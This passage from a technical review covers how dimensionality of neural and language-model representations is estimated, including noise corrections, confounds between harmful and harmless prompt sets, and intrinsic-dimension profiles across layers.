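Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, used the same fMRI dataset as Kay and colleagues but included all of the visual cortex that responded to the images. Their method finds directions that responses share across two repeats of one set of images, then measures the shared variance on held-out images. Unlike cvPCA, it therefore tests whether a direction generalises to new images.

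The variance followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.6 from the first direction to nearly the ten-thousandth. When Gauthaman and colleagues shuffled the image labels 5,000 times, the average shared variance fell to zero, and the real values were about ten times the upper limits of the shuffled ones. They conclude that the dimensionality is ill-defined, because any count of reliable directions would mainly reflect the size of the dataset.

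This and the 2 to 4 dimensions that Kay and colleagues found in the face region can both hold, because the PR can level off while the number of reliable directions keeps growing, as with the million-neuron recordings. For a power law with an exponent of 1.6, the PR levels off at about 4.5.

The exponent also depends on the estimator, so Gauthaman and colleagues warn against comparing their exponent with the one from cvPCA. They made a fairer comparison in *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex* (2024) by applying their method to primary visual cortex in both species. The exponent was 1.19 in mice and 1.85 in humans, which counts against a universal 1/n law. The mouse exponent is close to the 1.2 that Pospisil and Pillow found for the later directions. But both teams used the same mouse recordings, so the agreement supports the analysis but doesn't show whether other mice would give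 the same result.

### Two repeats in the participation ratio

Because the PR does not require any principal directions, a researcher can estimate it from two repeats and avoid the problem with cvPCA. Chun and colleagues add a second repeat to their correction for limited samples. In the denominator, before centring, they average

Φ⁽¹⁾_iα Φ⁽²⁾_jα Φ⁽¹⁾_iβ Φ⁽²⁾_jβ over i ≠ j and α ≠ β

where the number in brackets is the repeat and the other symbols mean the same as in the one-repeat version. The numerator multiplies the two repeats of each input. Two repeats are enough to remove independent noise, whether it adds to the response or multiplies it. Noise that persists from one repeat to the next, such as a slow drift in the recording, stays in the estimate as if it were signal.

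The noise also has to be independent between neurons. In the expression above, both neurons' responses to input i come from the first repeat, so a fluctuation that moves them together does not cancel. Suppose a large population has one signal direction and one shared noise direction with equal variance. The formula then gives a PR of about 0.5 instead of 1, even though the PR of an actual spectrum cannot be below 1.

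Pospisil and Pillow's method pairs the repeats differently and avoids this error. Let x_i and y_i be the centred activation vectors for the two repeats of input i. With many inputs, the PR is approximately

(average of x_i·y_i)² / (average of (x_i·y_j)(x_j·y_i) over i ≠ j)

Each input's two repeats now appear in different factors of the denominator, so noise shared by neurons within a repeat cancels too. In the same example, this version gives 1.

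### Sources of noise in a language model

The small differences between a language model's activations on repeated forward passes come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. Graphics processors may change that order depending on how many requests they handle together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) puts the usual difference at a few units in the last stored digit. Higher precision reduces this difference, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates by comparing 32-bit numbers with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format.

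This noise hardly affects the PR. Even if rounding changed activations by 1% of their typical variation, it would add only 0.01% to the variance and raise the PR by about 0.02%. It could matter more for nearest-neighbour estimators if some prompts were almost identical. A researcher can check by running the same prompts in batches of different sizes and comparing the resulting changes in activations with the distances between neighbours. *DiFR* (2025) describes software that gives identical results whenever the model, the program and the hardware stay the same. It also notes that differences can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, because the choice of parts can depend on the other text in the batch.

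Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, causes larger errors. Suppose each unit has a standard deviation of 1 and its activations are rounded to steps of 0.5. The rounding error has a variance of about 0.5²/12, or 2% of the unit's variance. If the errors are independent across 4,096 units and the signal has ten directions of equal variance, the PR rises only from 10 to 10.4. But the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the variance rises from 10 to about 2,100, because it includes about half of the noise directions. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) treats the tail of the spectrum of a model's token embeddings as white noise, with equal variance in every direction.

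Comparing the activations with those from a higher-precision run would reveal this rounding error. A second forward pass would not remove it, because the same input gives the same error each time. Whether to remove it depends on the question, since a quantized model computes with the rounded values.

Variation between sampled answers is the closest match to trial noise. A language model usually picks each new token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* explains that even a model that always picks the most likely token can give different answers if a rounding difference reverses the order of two nearly tied tokens. None of this affects activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. If activations are averaged over each answer, the averages from two separately sampled answers can serve as x_i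 and y_i, and their randomness is independent given the prompt. The signal is then the average activation over all the answers the model might give.

Mislabelled examples also distort the estimate, because they put activations in the wrong class. Suppose the activations for harmful prompts have a variance of 2 in each of 50 directions, but 5% of the prompts labelled harmful are actually harmless. If the centres of the two classes are 20 units apart and both classes have the same spread, the errors add a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 20², or 19, along the line between the centres. The PR of the class labelled harmful falls from 50 to about 22. With centres only 10 units apart, it falls to about 45. Repeating the prompts would not help, because the labels would still be wrong.

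Wording is probably the most important source of unwanted variation. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) studied more than 300,000 sentences built from templates, using a smaller model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The number of principal directions needed to hold 90% of the variance rose from 10 to 12 when one template slot varied to 36 or 37 when four did. Small controlled changes in wording can therefore spread variance across dozens of directions, though the figures may differ in a large language model.

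Researchers can remove this nuisance variation most easily when it lies in different directions from the property they want to study. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026) proposes a score for this separation. The method finds the directions in which activations predict class labels, then compares the strength of that signal with the remaining variance in the same directions. A high score means most of the nuisance variation lies in other directions. However, the score requires labels and treats every difference within a class as noise, including differences in meaning.

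### Can paraphrases serve as repeats?

Two wordings of the same request could take the place of two trials, with the variance they share counted as signal and the rest as noise. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used paraphrases for a related purpose. It took correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions and put each into five forms, the original and four with a short opening such as "Simply put". Within a set of directions chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers in Qwen2-7B, the variance was 243 between forms of the same answer and 4,224 between correct and incorrect answers. Wording mattered little in those directions, but the changes in wording were slight, and the result does not cover the rest of the activation space.

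*Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) comes closer to treating paraphrases as repeats. It averaged a language model's vectors over many paraphrases of a sentence and used the averages to predict brain activity in people reading the original. Averages of five or fewer paraphrases predicted worse than the original sentence's vector, but predictions improved steadily as more paraphrases were added and sometimes surpassed the original's. The study suggests that brain activity reflects both a sentence's content, which paraphrases share, and its exact form.

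Neither study estimates dimension from paraphrases, so this procedure is an inference from the work on brains. A researcher would write two wordings of each request, assign them at random to the x and y sets, and record the activation vector at the end of each prompt. The researcher would then centre each set and apply the two-repeat formula above, using the version that allows for shared noise. That version is essential because a change in wording affects many units together.

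Suppose the content of the requests has a variance of 1 in each of 20 directions, and wording adds a variance of 0.5 in each of 40 others. The PR is about 53 with one wording per request and 40 with the average of two. The two-repeat formula recovers the content's PR of 20. In simulations by Kay and colleagues, adding images improved the estimate of the signal's covariance more reliably than adding repeats of each image. This suggests that a researcher with a limited budget should usually add new requests before writing a third wording.

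The main weakness is that paraphrases can share nuisance features. Both wordings of a long request are likely to be long, and a language model that writes all the paraphrases may preserve the tone of the originals. The formula would count variation in these shared features as content, as it counts slow drift in a brain recording as signal. If the two wordings shared ten of the 40 nuisance directions in the example, the estimate would be about 28 instead of 20.

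Treating differences between paraphrases as noise can also discard information that matters. A blunt request and a euphemistic one may have the same purpose, but the model may represent only the blunt one as harmful, which a safety researcher would want to know. Researchers who write paraphrases have to decide which differences matter, whereas neuroscientists avoid that decision by presenting an identical stimulus on both trials.

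Translations would be a stricter test, because they share meaning but few words. The translated sentences that Chun and colleagues ran through Llama 3 would suit it. Using two languages as the two repeats would keep only the variation common to both. A much lower PR than with two English wordings would probably mean that some of the variation shared by the English pairs is specific to English, but it could also mean that the model represents some of the content differently in each language.

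Shuffling the pairs, as Gauthaman and colleagues did with their image labels, would test whether the shared variance could arise by chance. It would not detect shared nuisance features, because shuffling also separates the prompts that share them. A better control would pair different requests that match in length, tone and sentence structure. Any variance these pairs still shared would come from the matched features or from similar topics, and the researcher could compare it with the variance shared by true paraphrases.

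## Does the number describe the network or the inputs chosen?

Even an estimate free of noise and sampling bias describes only how a network responded to particular inputs. If those inputs vary in few ways, so will the activations, however many units the network has. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) turned this observation into a limit on dimensionality that neuroscientists can calculate. They wanted to explain why, in the 20 earlier experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys that they reviewed, a few dimensions usually captured a large share of the variance of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

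### A ceiling set by the task

Suppose a monkey takes time T to reach for a target. Activity in its motor cortex changes smoothly, so moments close together have similar activity. Let τ be roughly the time the activity takes to change appreciably. The activity can turn in a new direction only about once every τ, so a longer reach or faster-changing activity allows more dimensions.

The participation ratio (PR) makes this precise, since 1/PR is the average squared correlation between two activation vectors of equal length, here the activity at two moments. Suppose that moments a time s apart have a correlation of exp(−s²/τ²), which falls to about 37% when s equals τ. If T is several times τ, most pairs of moments are too far apart to be correlated, and the average squared correlation over all pairs is about √(π/2) × τ/T. Inverting this gives

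PR ≈ √(2/π) × T/τ, or about 0.8 T/τ

Any further structure lowers the PR, so this value is a ceiling. If the activity returns to an earlier pattern, for instance, distant moments become correlated, which raises the average and lowers the PR. Most tasks also vary in more than time. For a task with K variables, Gao and colleagues proved that

PR ≤ C × (L₁/λ₁) × (L₂/λ₂) × … × (L_K/λ_K)

where L is the range of each variable and λ is the distance over which activity stays correlated as that variable changes. The constant C depends on the shape of the correlations, and is about 0.8 per variable for the bell-shaped curve above. They call the right-hand side the neural task complexity. The PR also cannot exceed the number of recorded neurons, but that number does not appear in the formula.

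They tested the limit on recordings from two monkeys reaching in eight directions, averaging the activity over many reaches in each direction. The two variables are time, which spans 600 milliseconds, and reach angle, which spans a full circle.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation distance in time | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation distance in angle | 104° | 109° |
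| Ceiling on the PR | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured PR | 7.1 | 4.6 |

On this account, recording all 500 million or so neurons in the monkey's motor cortex would not raise the PR above 10.5 or 8.6, provided the unrecorded neurons respond as smoothly as the recorded ones. Gao and colleagues could not add neurons, so they discarded two thirds of monkey H's and half of monkey G's, which left the PR largely unchanged. When they analysed only part of each reach, the PR rose in proportion to the part's length, as the formula predicts.

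They conclude that the motor cortex is about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of its activity allow. That overstates the result for monkey G, whose PR was 53% of the ceiling. To show that activity doesn't have to come near the ceiling, they also simulated a network whose connections kept it well below, and its PR was 39% of the ceiling. The two percentages are close enough that they don't clearly distinguish a brain limited by its task from one limited by its own wiring. The test with partial reaches is better evidence that the task mattered.

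The formula partly answers this question, because the experiment sets the ranges and the network's response determines the correlation distances. De and Chaudhuri's result for tuning curves has the same form, since narrower tuning means a shorter correlation distance and so more directions. Gao and Ganguli (2015) concluded in an earlier review, *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, that neuroscientists need more complex tasks, because recording more neurons will not by itself produce richer data. Gao and colleagues later predicted a ceiling of about 25 for reaches to every point on a sphere around the shoulder. Their calculation lets both angles run through a full circle, which covers the sphere twice, so about 13 would be closer.

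A simple task makes a wide language model look low-dimensional for the same reason. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the closest equivalent to the monkey's reach because the count varies smoothly over a fixed range. Text with longer lines would allow a higher PR if the correlation distance stayed the same.

Most sets of prompts have no such smooth variable, but a template imposes a similar limit. A template with three slots and five options for each produces 125 different prompts. Their activations can span at most 124 directions after centring, whether the model has 1,000 units or 10,000. If each option adds its own fixed vector to the activations, the limit drops to 12, because the five options in each of the three slots can differ from their average in only four directions.

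### One visual cortex, three films

An experiment on the monkey visual system shows how much the choice of inputs matters when the network stays the same. In *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016) showed anaesthetised macaques three 30-second films: a sequence of drifting striped patterns called gratings, a monkey wading through water, and white noise, in which every pixel flickers at random. They repeated each film 120 times, averaged the responses, and counted the principal directions needed to explain 90% of the variance.

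They also applied this count to the pixels of the films, which gave 24 directions for the gratings, 64 for the natural film and 459 for the noise. The dimensions of the neurons' responses followed the same order in both animals, but the differences were much smaller because the recordings contained only 61 and 81 neurons. Firing rates do not explain the order, because the natural film produced the highest rates and the noise film the highest dimension.

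For the same neurons, which film produced the higher dimension depended on how much of each film Cowley and colleagues analysed. In one-second windows, the natural film no longer had a higher dimension than the gratings. Successive frames of natural footage look alike, while a second of the gratings film contains at least three different orientations. When they shuffled the moments of each film, so that a one-second window drew on the whole 30 seconds, the natural film again had the higher dimension.

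In a simpler comparison using only gratings, the responses to two orientations 30° apart needed 1.62 times as many dimensions as the responses to one. Adding more orientations kept raising the number of dimensions, but more slowly after the sixth, when the added gratings repeated earlier orientations but drifted the opposite way. These measurements were of the same cortex and differed only in what the monkeys saw.

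The number also depends on the network. Cowley and colleagues put the three films through an artificial network trained to recognise objects in photographs. In its earliest layer, the order of the films by dimension was the same as in the visual cortex, but in deeper layers the dimension rose for the natural film and fell for the gratings and the noise. Because the films were the same for every layer, those changes come from the network's processing. Cowley and colleagues compare only relative dimensions and claim no absolute dimension for the visual cortex.

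### When does the count of different words matter?

In language models, the variety of the final words can determine which of two sets has the higher dimension. The reversal between nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B came from a larger experiment in which Osman and colleagues varied the number of different words while keeping the sample size constant. Each input was a Wikipedia passage of three full sentences and part of a fourth, ending at a chosen noun. They recorded the activation vector for that noun at every layer.

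Each set had 10,000 different passages, and only the variety of the final word changed from set to set. In one set, all the passages ended in the same noun, and in another, each ended in a different noun. Nine sets lay in between, such as one with 100 nouns and 100 passages for each. Osman and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension with GRIDE, which compares the distances from a point to its k/2-th and k-th nearest neighbours. They used values of k from 16 to 512.

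The estimated dimension first fell as the number of nouns in a set increased, then rose until it levelled off, so more variety did not always mean a higher dimension. The number of nouns at which the estimate began to rise was different for each k.

Counting neighbours explains the switch. Let N be the number of passages and n the number of different nouns, so each noun has m = N/n passages. Suppose that a noun's activations in different contexts lie closer to one another than to those of other nouns, so that each noun forms its own cluster. Any point then has m − 1 others in its cluster. If k is less than m, both neighbours can come from that cluster, and the estimate describes how one word varies with its context. Once k reaches m, the farther neighbour has to be a different noun. The switch therefore begins when

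N/n = k, or n = N/k

For 10,000 passages and k = 128, this is about 78 nouns. The nearer neighbour, the 64th, must also be a different noun once m is 64 or less, at about 156 nouns. Beyond that point the estimate describes how different nouns lie relative to one another. Three of the sets show the change:

| Different nouns | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | The estimate describes |
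|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | Can be the same noun | Can be the same noun | One noun in different contexts |
| 100 | 100 | Can be the same noun | Must be another noun | A mixture |
| 250 | 40 | Must be another noun | Must be another noun | Different nouns |

The prediction has no adjustable numbers, and it held in all eight models that Osman and colleagues tested: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It also held with MLE in place of GRIDE, and for a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words. When they plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six values of k roughly coincided.

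They also checked the assumption about clusters. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours shared its noun. By the last layers, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the sets with the most nouns, still far above chance. This change can distort comparisons between layers. In a set near the switch, the estimate starts low and jumps in the late layers as the clusters loosen. This produces a sharp peak that is easy to mistake for a stage in the model's processing.

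The explanation for the switch is much better supported than the explanation for the trends on either side of it. Osman and colleagues suggest that more passages per noun fill out its cluster in more directions, and that more nouns reveal more of the space that nouns occupy, but they tested neither idea. The passages also came only from English Wikipedia.

Their argument implies that the original comparison of nouns with prepositions measured something different for each class. The comparison used k = 128 and 10,000 samples of each class. The 43 or so prepositions averaged about 230 samples each, so most of their estimates would have described a single preposition in different contexts. The 2,600 nouns averaged about four samples each, so their estimates described differences between nouns.

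In the matched comparison, each of the 25 words per class had 400 samples, so both estimates described single words in context. The higher figure for prepositions suggests that a preposition's activations vary with context along more dimensions than a noun's do. The comparison doesn't show whether nouns as a class spread over more dimensions than prepositions as a class. To measure that with the same samples, GRIDE would need a k of at least 800. With eight passages per word, it would need a k of only 16, but 25 words would then supply just 200 points.

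In natural text, some words are far more common than others, so at a single value of k the estimate can reflect context for common words and differences between words for rare ones. This makes N/k only a rough guide, and the share of neighbours with the same final word is a better check.

### How prompt sets differ apart from harm

Researchers who compare harmful with harmless prompts usually take the two classes from different sources. Suppose the harmful prompts all follow one template and the harmless ones come from real users. If the amounts of variation are the same as in the earlier paraphrase example, the harmless set has a PR of about 53, while the harmful set, whose wording never changes, has a PR of 20. The model appears to compress harmful requests, although the content of both classes has the same dimension.

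Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured how a template affects dimensionality. They generated 17-word sentences with 12 slots, each filled from a list of 50 words. They tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three free choices per sentence but kept every word equally common. At every layer of the three Pythia models they examined most closely, both the TwoNN estimate and the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance fell as the number of free choices fell.

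TwoNN's estimates for three and 12 free choices differed by about 25, although the number of choices differed by only nine, perhaps because a choice among 50 words is not one smooth coordinate. Across models of different widths, the variance-cutoff count grew in proportion to width, while the TwoNN estimate stayed in about the same range. A comparison of linear dimension between two models therefore reflects their widths even when the prompts are identical.

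Benchmark prompts have stronger patterns than a researcher might expect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate several standard sets of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets. But a simple classifier given only the words and short phrases in each prompt, with no access to a language model, usually exceeded 95%.

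They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about bread. The probes classed most of these harmless rewrites as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37% depending on the model and the prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the rewrites in a different style, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

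This shows that the phrasing of these benchmarks is distinctive enough for a probe to detect in the activations. The models may still represent harm, because harm and phrasing went together in the training data, so training did not require the probes to separate them. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, not dimension, but a difference in phrasing that a probe can detect could also affect an estimate of dimension.

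In models without a chat format, researchers often record the last token of the prompt, so the choice of final word can affect the estimate. If 1,000 harmful prompts end in one of 20 nouns and 1,000 harmless prompts each end in a different word, GRIDE with k = 16 compares contexts of the same noun in the harmful class but different words in the harmless class. Punctuation can have a similar effect if prompts in one class end in question marks and those in the other end in full stops.

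This confound takes a different form in chat models. Their software wraps each prompt in a fixed template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so the last token is often the same for every prompt. The closest case in Osman and colleagues' experiment is the set with a single noun, where all neighbours share the final word at any k. When every prompt ends with the same token, variation in the final word cannot cause a switch, but prompts may still cluster for other reasons, such as a shared topic or opening phrase.

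The same counting argument should apply to those clusters, though nobody has tested this. In the earlier example of 50 harmful requests in 20 wordings, each cluster would have 20 members if prompts with the same request lie close together. GRIDE would then measure variation among wordings of one request at k = 16, and differences between requests at k = 40 or more. A set of 1,000 unrelated harmless prompts would have no such clusters, so its estimate would measure differences between requests at any k. A researcher can find out which case applies by counting how many of each prompt's neighbours share its request, wording or topic.

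### Controls and what each rules out

The most direct remedy is to match the two sets of prompts. Matching their vocabulary means using the same number of different words with the same frequencies, as Osman and colleagues did, not just the same number of prompts. The final words matter most when activations come from the last token, while the whole prompt's vocabulary matters when they are averaged over all tokens. The two sets should also have the same spread of lengths and cover the same topics in the same proportions. If the harmful prompts are all about chemistry, for example, the harmless ones should be too.

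Rewrites like those of Wang and colleagues match grammar and length and keep the prompts paired, but two checks are still necessary. The first is whether the rewritten set has a smaller vocabulary, since many harmful words may have been replaced by the same few harmless ones. The second is whether the model is responding to the harmful words themselves, which also differ between the sets, since it may respond to an alarming word even in a harmless request. Wang and colleagues found that probes flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts with such words, like a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

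Shuffling the labels tests whether a difference in dimension could be due to chance. The researcher reassigns the labels at random across both classes, keeping the class sizes fixed, and measures the difference again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely cause. But shuffling also spreads the templates and topics over both classes, so a significant result could still come entirely from wording. With matched pairs, the researcher can instead swap the labels at random within each pair. Both shuffled sets then keep the same mix of grammar and length, so those features cannot explain a significant difference. Rewordings of one request should get the same label in each shuffle, because treating them as independent makes chance differences look too small.

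One useful null model shuffles the words within each prompt, which keeps the vocabulary and length but destroys the meaning. If harmful and harmless prompts still differ in dimension by as much, word choice and length are enough to explain the difference. If the difference disappears, the result is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the TwoNN estimates of trained models and narrowed their range, so the difference might disappear only because all the estimates became similar. The variance-cutoff estimates rose for the same shuffled sentences, so the effect of shuffling also depends on the measure.

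It also helps to compare the model with an untrained copy. Lee and colleagues found that sentences with more free choices already had a higher dimension when the model's weights were still random. If a difference between harmful and harmless prompts also appears in an untrained model, a learned concept of harm isn't needed to explain it.

For nearest-neighbour estimators, a researcher can also generate random points with the same mean and covariance as each class. If these points reproduce the difference between the classes, the eigenvalue spectra account for it, and the researcher need not assume that the classes lie on differently shaped surfaces. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing with purely random activations, but this is a much weaker null model. By the sampling law, such activations would have a PR of about 98 for 100 prompts and 4,096 units, and almost any real set of prompts would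 have a lower PR.

| Control | What it rules out as the cause | What could still be the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Matched vocabulary | One class having more varied words | Length, topic, sentence structure |
| Matched length | One class having more varied lengths | Vocabulary, topic |
| Matched topics | One class covering more subjects | Wording, tone |
| Harmless rewrites | Grammar, length, template | The harmful words themselves |
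| Labels shuffled across all prompts | Chance | Any consistent difference between the sets |
| Words shuffled within prompts | Vocabulary and length alone, if the difference disappears and the estimates have not all converged | Word order, grammar, meaning |
| Untrained model | The inputs and the model's design alone, if the difference is absent | Anything learned, including style |
| Random points with the same covariance | The spectrum alone, if the difference disappears | Curvature, clusters, uneven density |

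If harmful requests in actual use cover fewer topics than harmless ones, matching the two sets by topic removes a real difference that a monitor would encounter every day. A study to help design the monitor would therefore use prompts in the proportions that users send them, but testing whether harmfulness itself changes the dimension requires matched pairs. The two studies could reach opposite answers with the same model.

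## What do dimension profiles across a language model's layers show?

A dimension profile gives one dimension estimate per layer of a model. The same inputs pass through every layer, so comparing layers avoids mismatched prompts. In many networks, the estimated intrinsic dimension rises in the early or middle layers and falls later.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found this shape in protein and image models that share the basic design of language models. They ran about 25,000 protein sequences through ESM-2, a family of models that predict missing parts of a protein. They averaged each sequence's activation vectors over its tokens and estimated the dimension with TwoNN. In the largest of three models, the estimate rose to about 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7, and rose again towards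 the output. In the image models, the estimate peaked between 25 and 32, then fell to about 22.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models with 32 layers each, including Llama-3-8B and OPT-6.7B. They took 20-word sequences from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection, and used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of the last token's activation vectors at every layer. All five models had a main peak in dimension, which ran from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of them and from about layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT. Shuffling the text greatly reduced the peak, and untrained models had none, so the peak depends on both ordinary language and learned weights.

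The middle peak also appears across a range of neighbourhood scales. Osman and colleagues found it at every k from 16 to 512, whether or not the neighbours shared a final word. Cheng and colleagues also found a second, usually smaller peak near the output, which they did not explain. Their samples mixed common and rare final words, so part of this peak could come from the switch between same-word and different-word neighbours.

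### The peak as an abstraction phase

Cheng and colleagues interpret the main peak as the phase in which a model first turns wording into grammar and meaning. To test this, they trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. Accuracy at recovering a sentence's length began to fall at or just before the start of the peak. Accuracy generally reached its maximum during the peak on three other tasks: detecting two swapped words, detecting a word that made no sense in its sentence, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. OPT is the most informative case because its peak comes late, and these changes came late too.

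But after the peak, accuracy on grammar and meaning stayed high while the estimated dimension fell. A model therefore doesn't need a high dimension to keep this information, and the peak at most marks where the information becomes available.

Valeriani and colleagues instead found the most meaningful layers in the low-dimensional stretch after the peak. They tested whether a protein's nearest neighbours belonged to the same superfamily, a group that includes distant relatives, and whether an image's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. This test is stricter than training a classifier, which can find a category even if it accounts for little of the variance. Nearest neighbours share a category only if it has a large effect on distances. Both findings could therefore be right if a classifier can read meaning at the peak, but meaning dominates distances only after other variation has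 shrunk. The two studies also differ in their data and in whether they averaged over tokens, and those differences could explain the disagreement instead.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence by comparing sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined their clauses. A chain of "that" clauses nests each clause inside the one before, while "and" leaves them side by side. In six models, the two profiles overlapped at first and then separated, usually during the peak or just before it. After that, the nested sentences had the higher estimated dimension. Length and vocabulary cannot explain this difference, because the paired sentences were almost identical.

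Another comparison placed a clause in the middle of a sentence or at its end. The middle position, which people find harder to process, gave a higher estimate until about the peak. After that the profiles merged, and in four of the six models their order reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest this reversal happens because the last token lies inside the clause only when the clause comes at the end. So even with matched sentences, the result depends on which token the activations are taken from.

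Brain recordings offer less direct support. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* used each layer's activations to predict brain activity in people listening to podcasts. Across the layers of nine models, prediction accuracy correlated with estimated dimension at 0.76 for fMRI and 0.43 for electrodes on the brain. Any two quantities that peak in the middle layers will correlate, so this is weak evidence of a direct link. Stronger evidence is that training the models to predict brain activity raised both their estimated dimension and the semantic content of their activations. However, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that image captions predicted brain activity best in the layers after the high-dimensional phase.

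Researchers have also linked the peak to decisions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* tested 28 models on tasks that included multiple-choice questions, and applied each model's output step to its middle layers to see where the right answer emerged. On science questions, accuracy rose most sharply after the peak. On arithmetic problems, accuracy in the larger models started to rise at a low point in the profile. The peak was clearest in the vectors that each layer's feed-forward network adds to the residual stream, while the residual stream changed more gradually. The study describes the link between dimension and decisions as correlational.

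### Estimates far below the layer width

Every study finds estimates far below the number of units. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports about 20 to 25 dimensions for the paths that activations follow during reasoning, whatever the subject or the size of the model. The other figures are similar:

| Study | Models | Layer width | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Three protein models | 480 to 2,560 | Peaks of 20 to 32, then 5 to 7 |
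| Cheng and colleagues | Five language models | 4,096 | Tens |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* | Six small language models | 768 to 2,048 | Peaks of 19 to 22 |
| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | 28 language models | 768 to 4,096 | 5 to 37 |

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* treats its estimate as the dimension of a smooth surface that contains all of a layer's possible activations. The agreement between studies may not support this, because it could come from the estimators. In the benchmark on synthetic recordings, TwoNN gave similar values for data with 10, 20 and 40 dimensions.

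The highest estimate in a profile also depends on the inputs, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Baroni and colleagues found that it largely followed the length of the text. It was highest for 100-word passages, lower for 18-word sentences, and lower still for sentences of about 8 to 13 words.

Calibration can change the height of a peak even more. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* compared activations from four image networks with simulated clouds of known dimension. One version of the method matched the average angle between neighbours, and another left the angle out because differences in vector length can distort it. At the peak, the first version's estimates were 100 to 214 dimensions lower than the second's. The second version produced the same rise and fall as TwoNN and MLE, so the shape of a profile is much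 better supported than its height.

### Why the true dimension should not rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that even the shape is misleading. They start from the quantity that TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all aim to estimate, the pointwise dimension. Let μ(x, r) be the probability that a new data point falls within a distance r of x. The pointwise dimension is

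d(x) = limit of ln μ(x, r) / ln r as r shrinks to zero

On a smooth surface of D dimensions, μ(x, r) is proportional to r^D for small r, so d(x) equals D.

The argument treats a layer as a function f that turns one activation vector into another. The function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that, for any two points x and y,

distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ L × distance between x and y

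Every point within distance r of x then maps to a point within Lr of f(x). A ball of radius s around f(x) therefore has at least the probability of a ball of radius s/L around x, which is proportional to s^D because L contributes only a constant factor. The probability around f(x) shrinks no faster than s^D, so the dimension there is at most D. A Lipschitz map can lower the dimension, for example by flattening a sheet into a line, but cannot raise it.

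Most parts of a neural network are Lipschitz, including matrix multiplication, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions. Standard attention, which moves information between tokens' vectors, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this in an appendix and restrict the theorem to bounded inputs for standard attention. This restriction matters little in practice, because a fixed model with prompts of limited length has bounded activations.

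Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the true dimension can never rise from one layer to the next, so a rising profile cannot be tracking it. A constant bias in the estimates would not explain the rise, because the estimates would still have to follow the true dimension's direction of change. Treating the data as several separate surfaces would not explain it either, since this limit applies to each surface. In image networks, the estimates rose even within single classes of image.

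### Does the theorem cover last-token activations?

The theorem assumes that each layer's cloud is a function of the previous layer's cloud. This is true of the image networks in which researchers first saw the hump, if the cloud includes all of a layer's activations. A cloud of last-token vectors in a language model doesn't meet this assumption, because attention makes the last token's vector at each layer also depend on the vectors of all the earlier tokens at the previous layer.

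For example, suppose every prompt has two tokens. The second is always the same, and the first has a vector that can lie anywhere along a line. Before the first layer, the second token's vector is the same for every prompt, so the last-token cloud is a single point, with dimension zero. If attention then copies the first token's vector into the second, the cloud becomes a line and its dimension rises to one, even though every step is Lipschitz.

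The theorem does apply to the whole prompt. If the vectors of all 20 tokens are joined into one list of 81,920 numbers, each layer's list is a function of the previous layer's list, so the dimension of the cloud of lists cannot rise from layer to layer. The last token's vector is part of the list, so its dimension can rise as the layers add context, but never above that of the whole prompt at the input. Valeriani and colleagues' averages over tokens can also rise in dimension, because two prompts with the same average at one layer can have different averages at the next.

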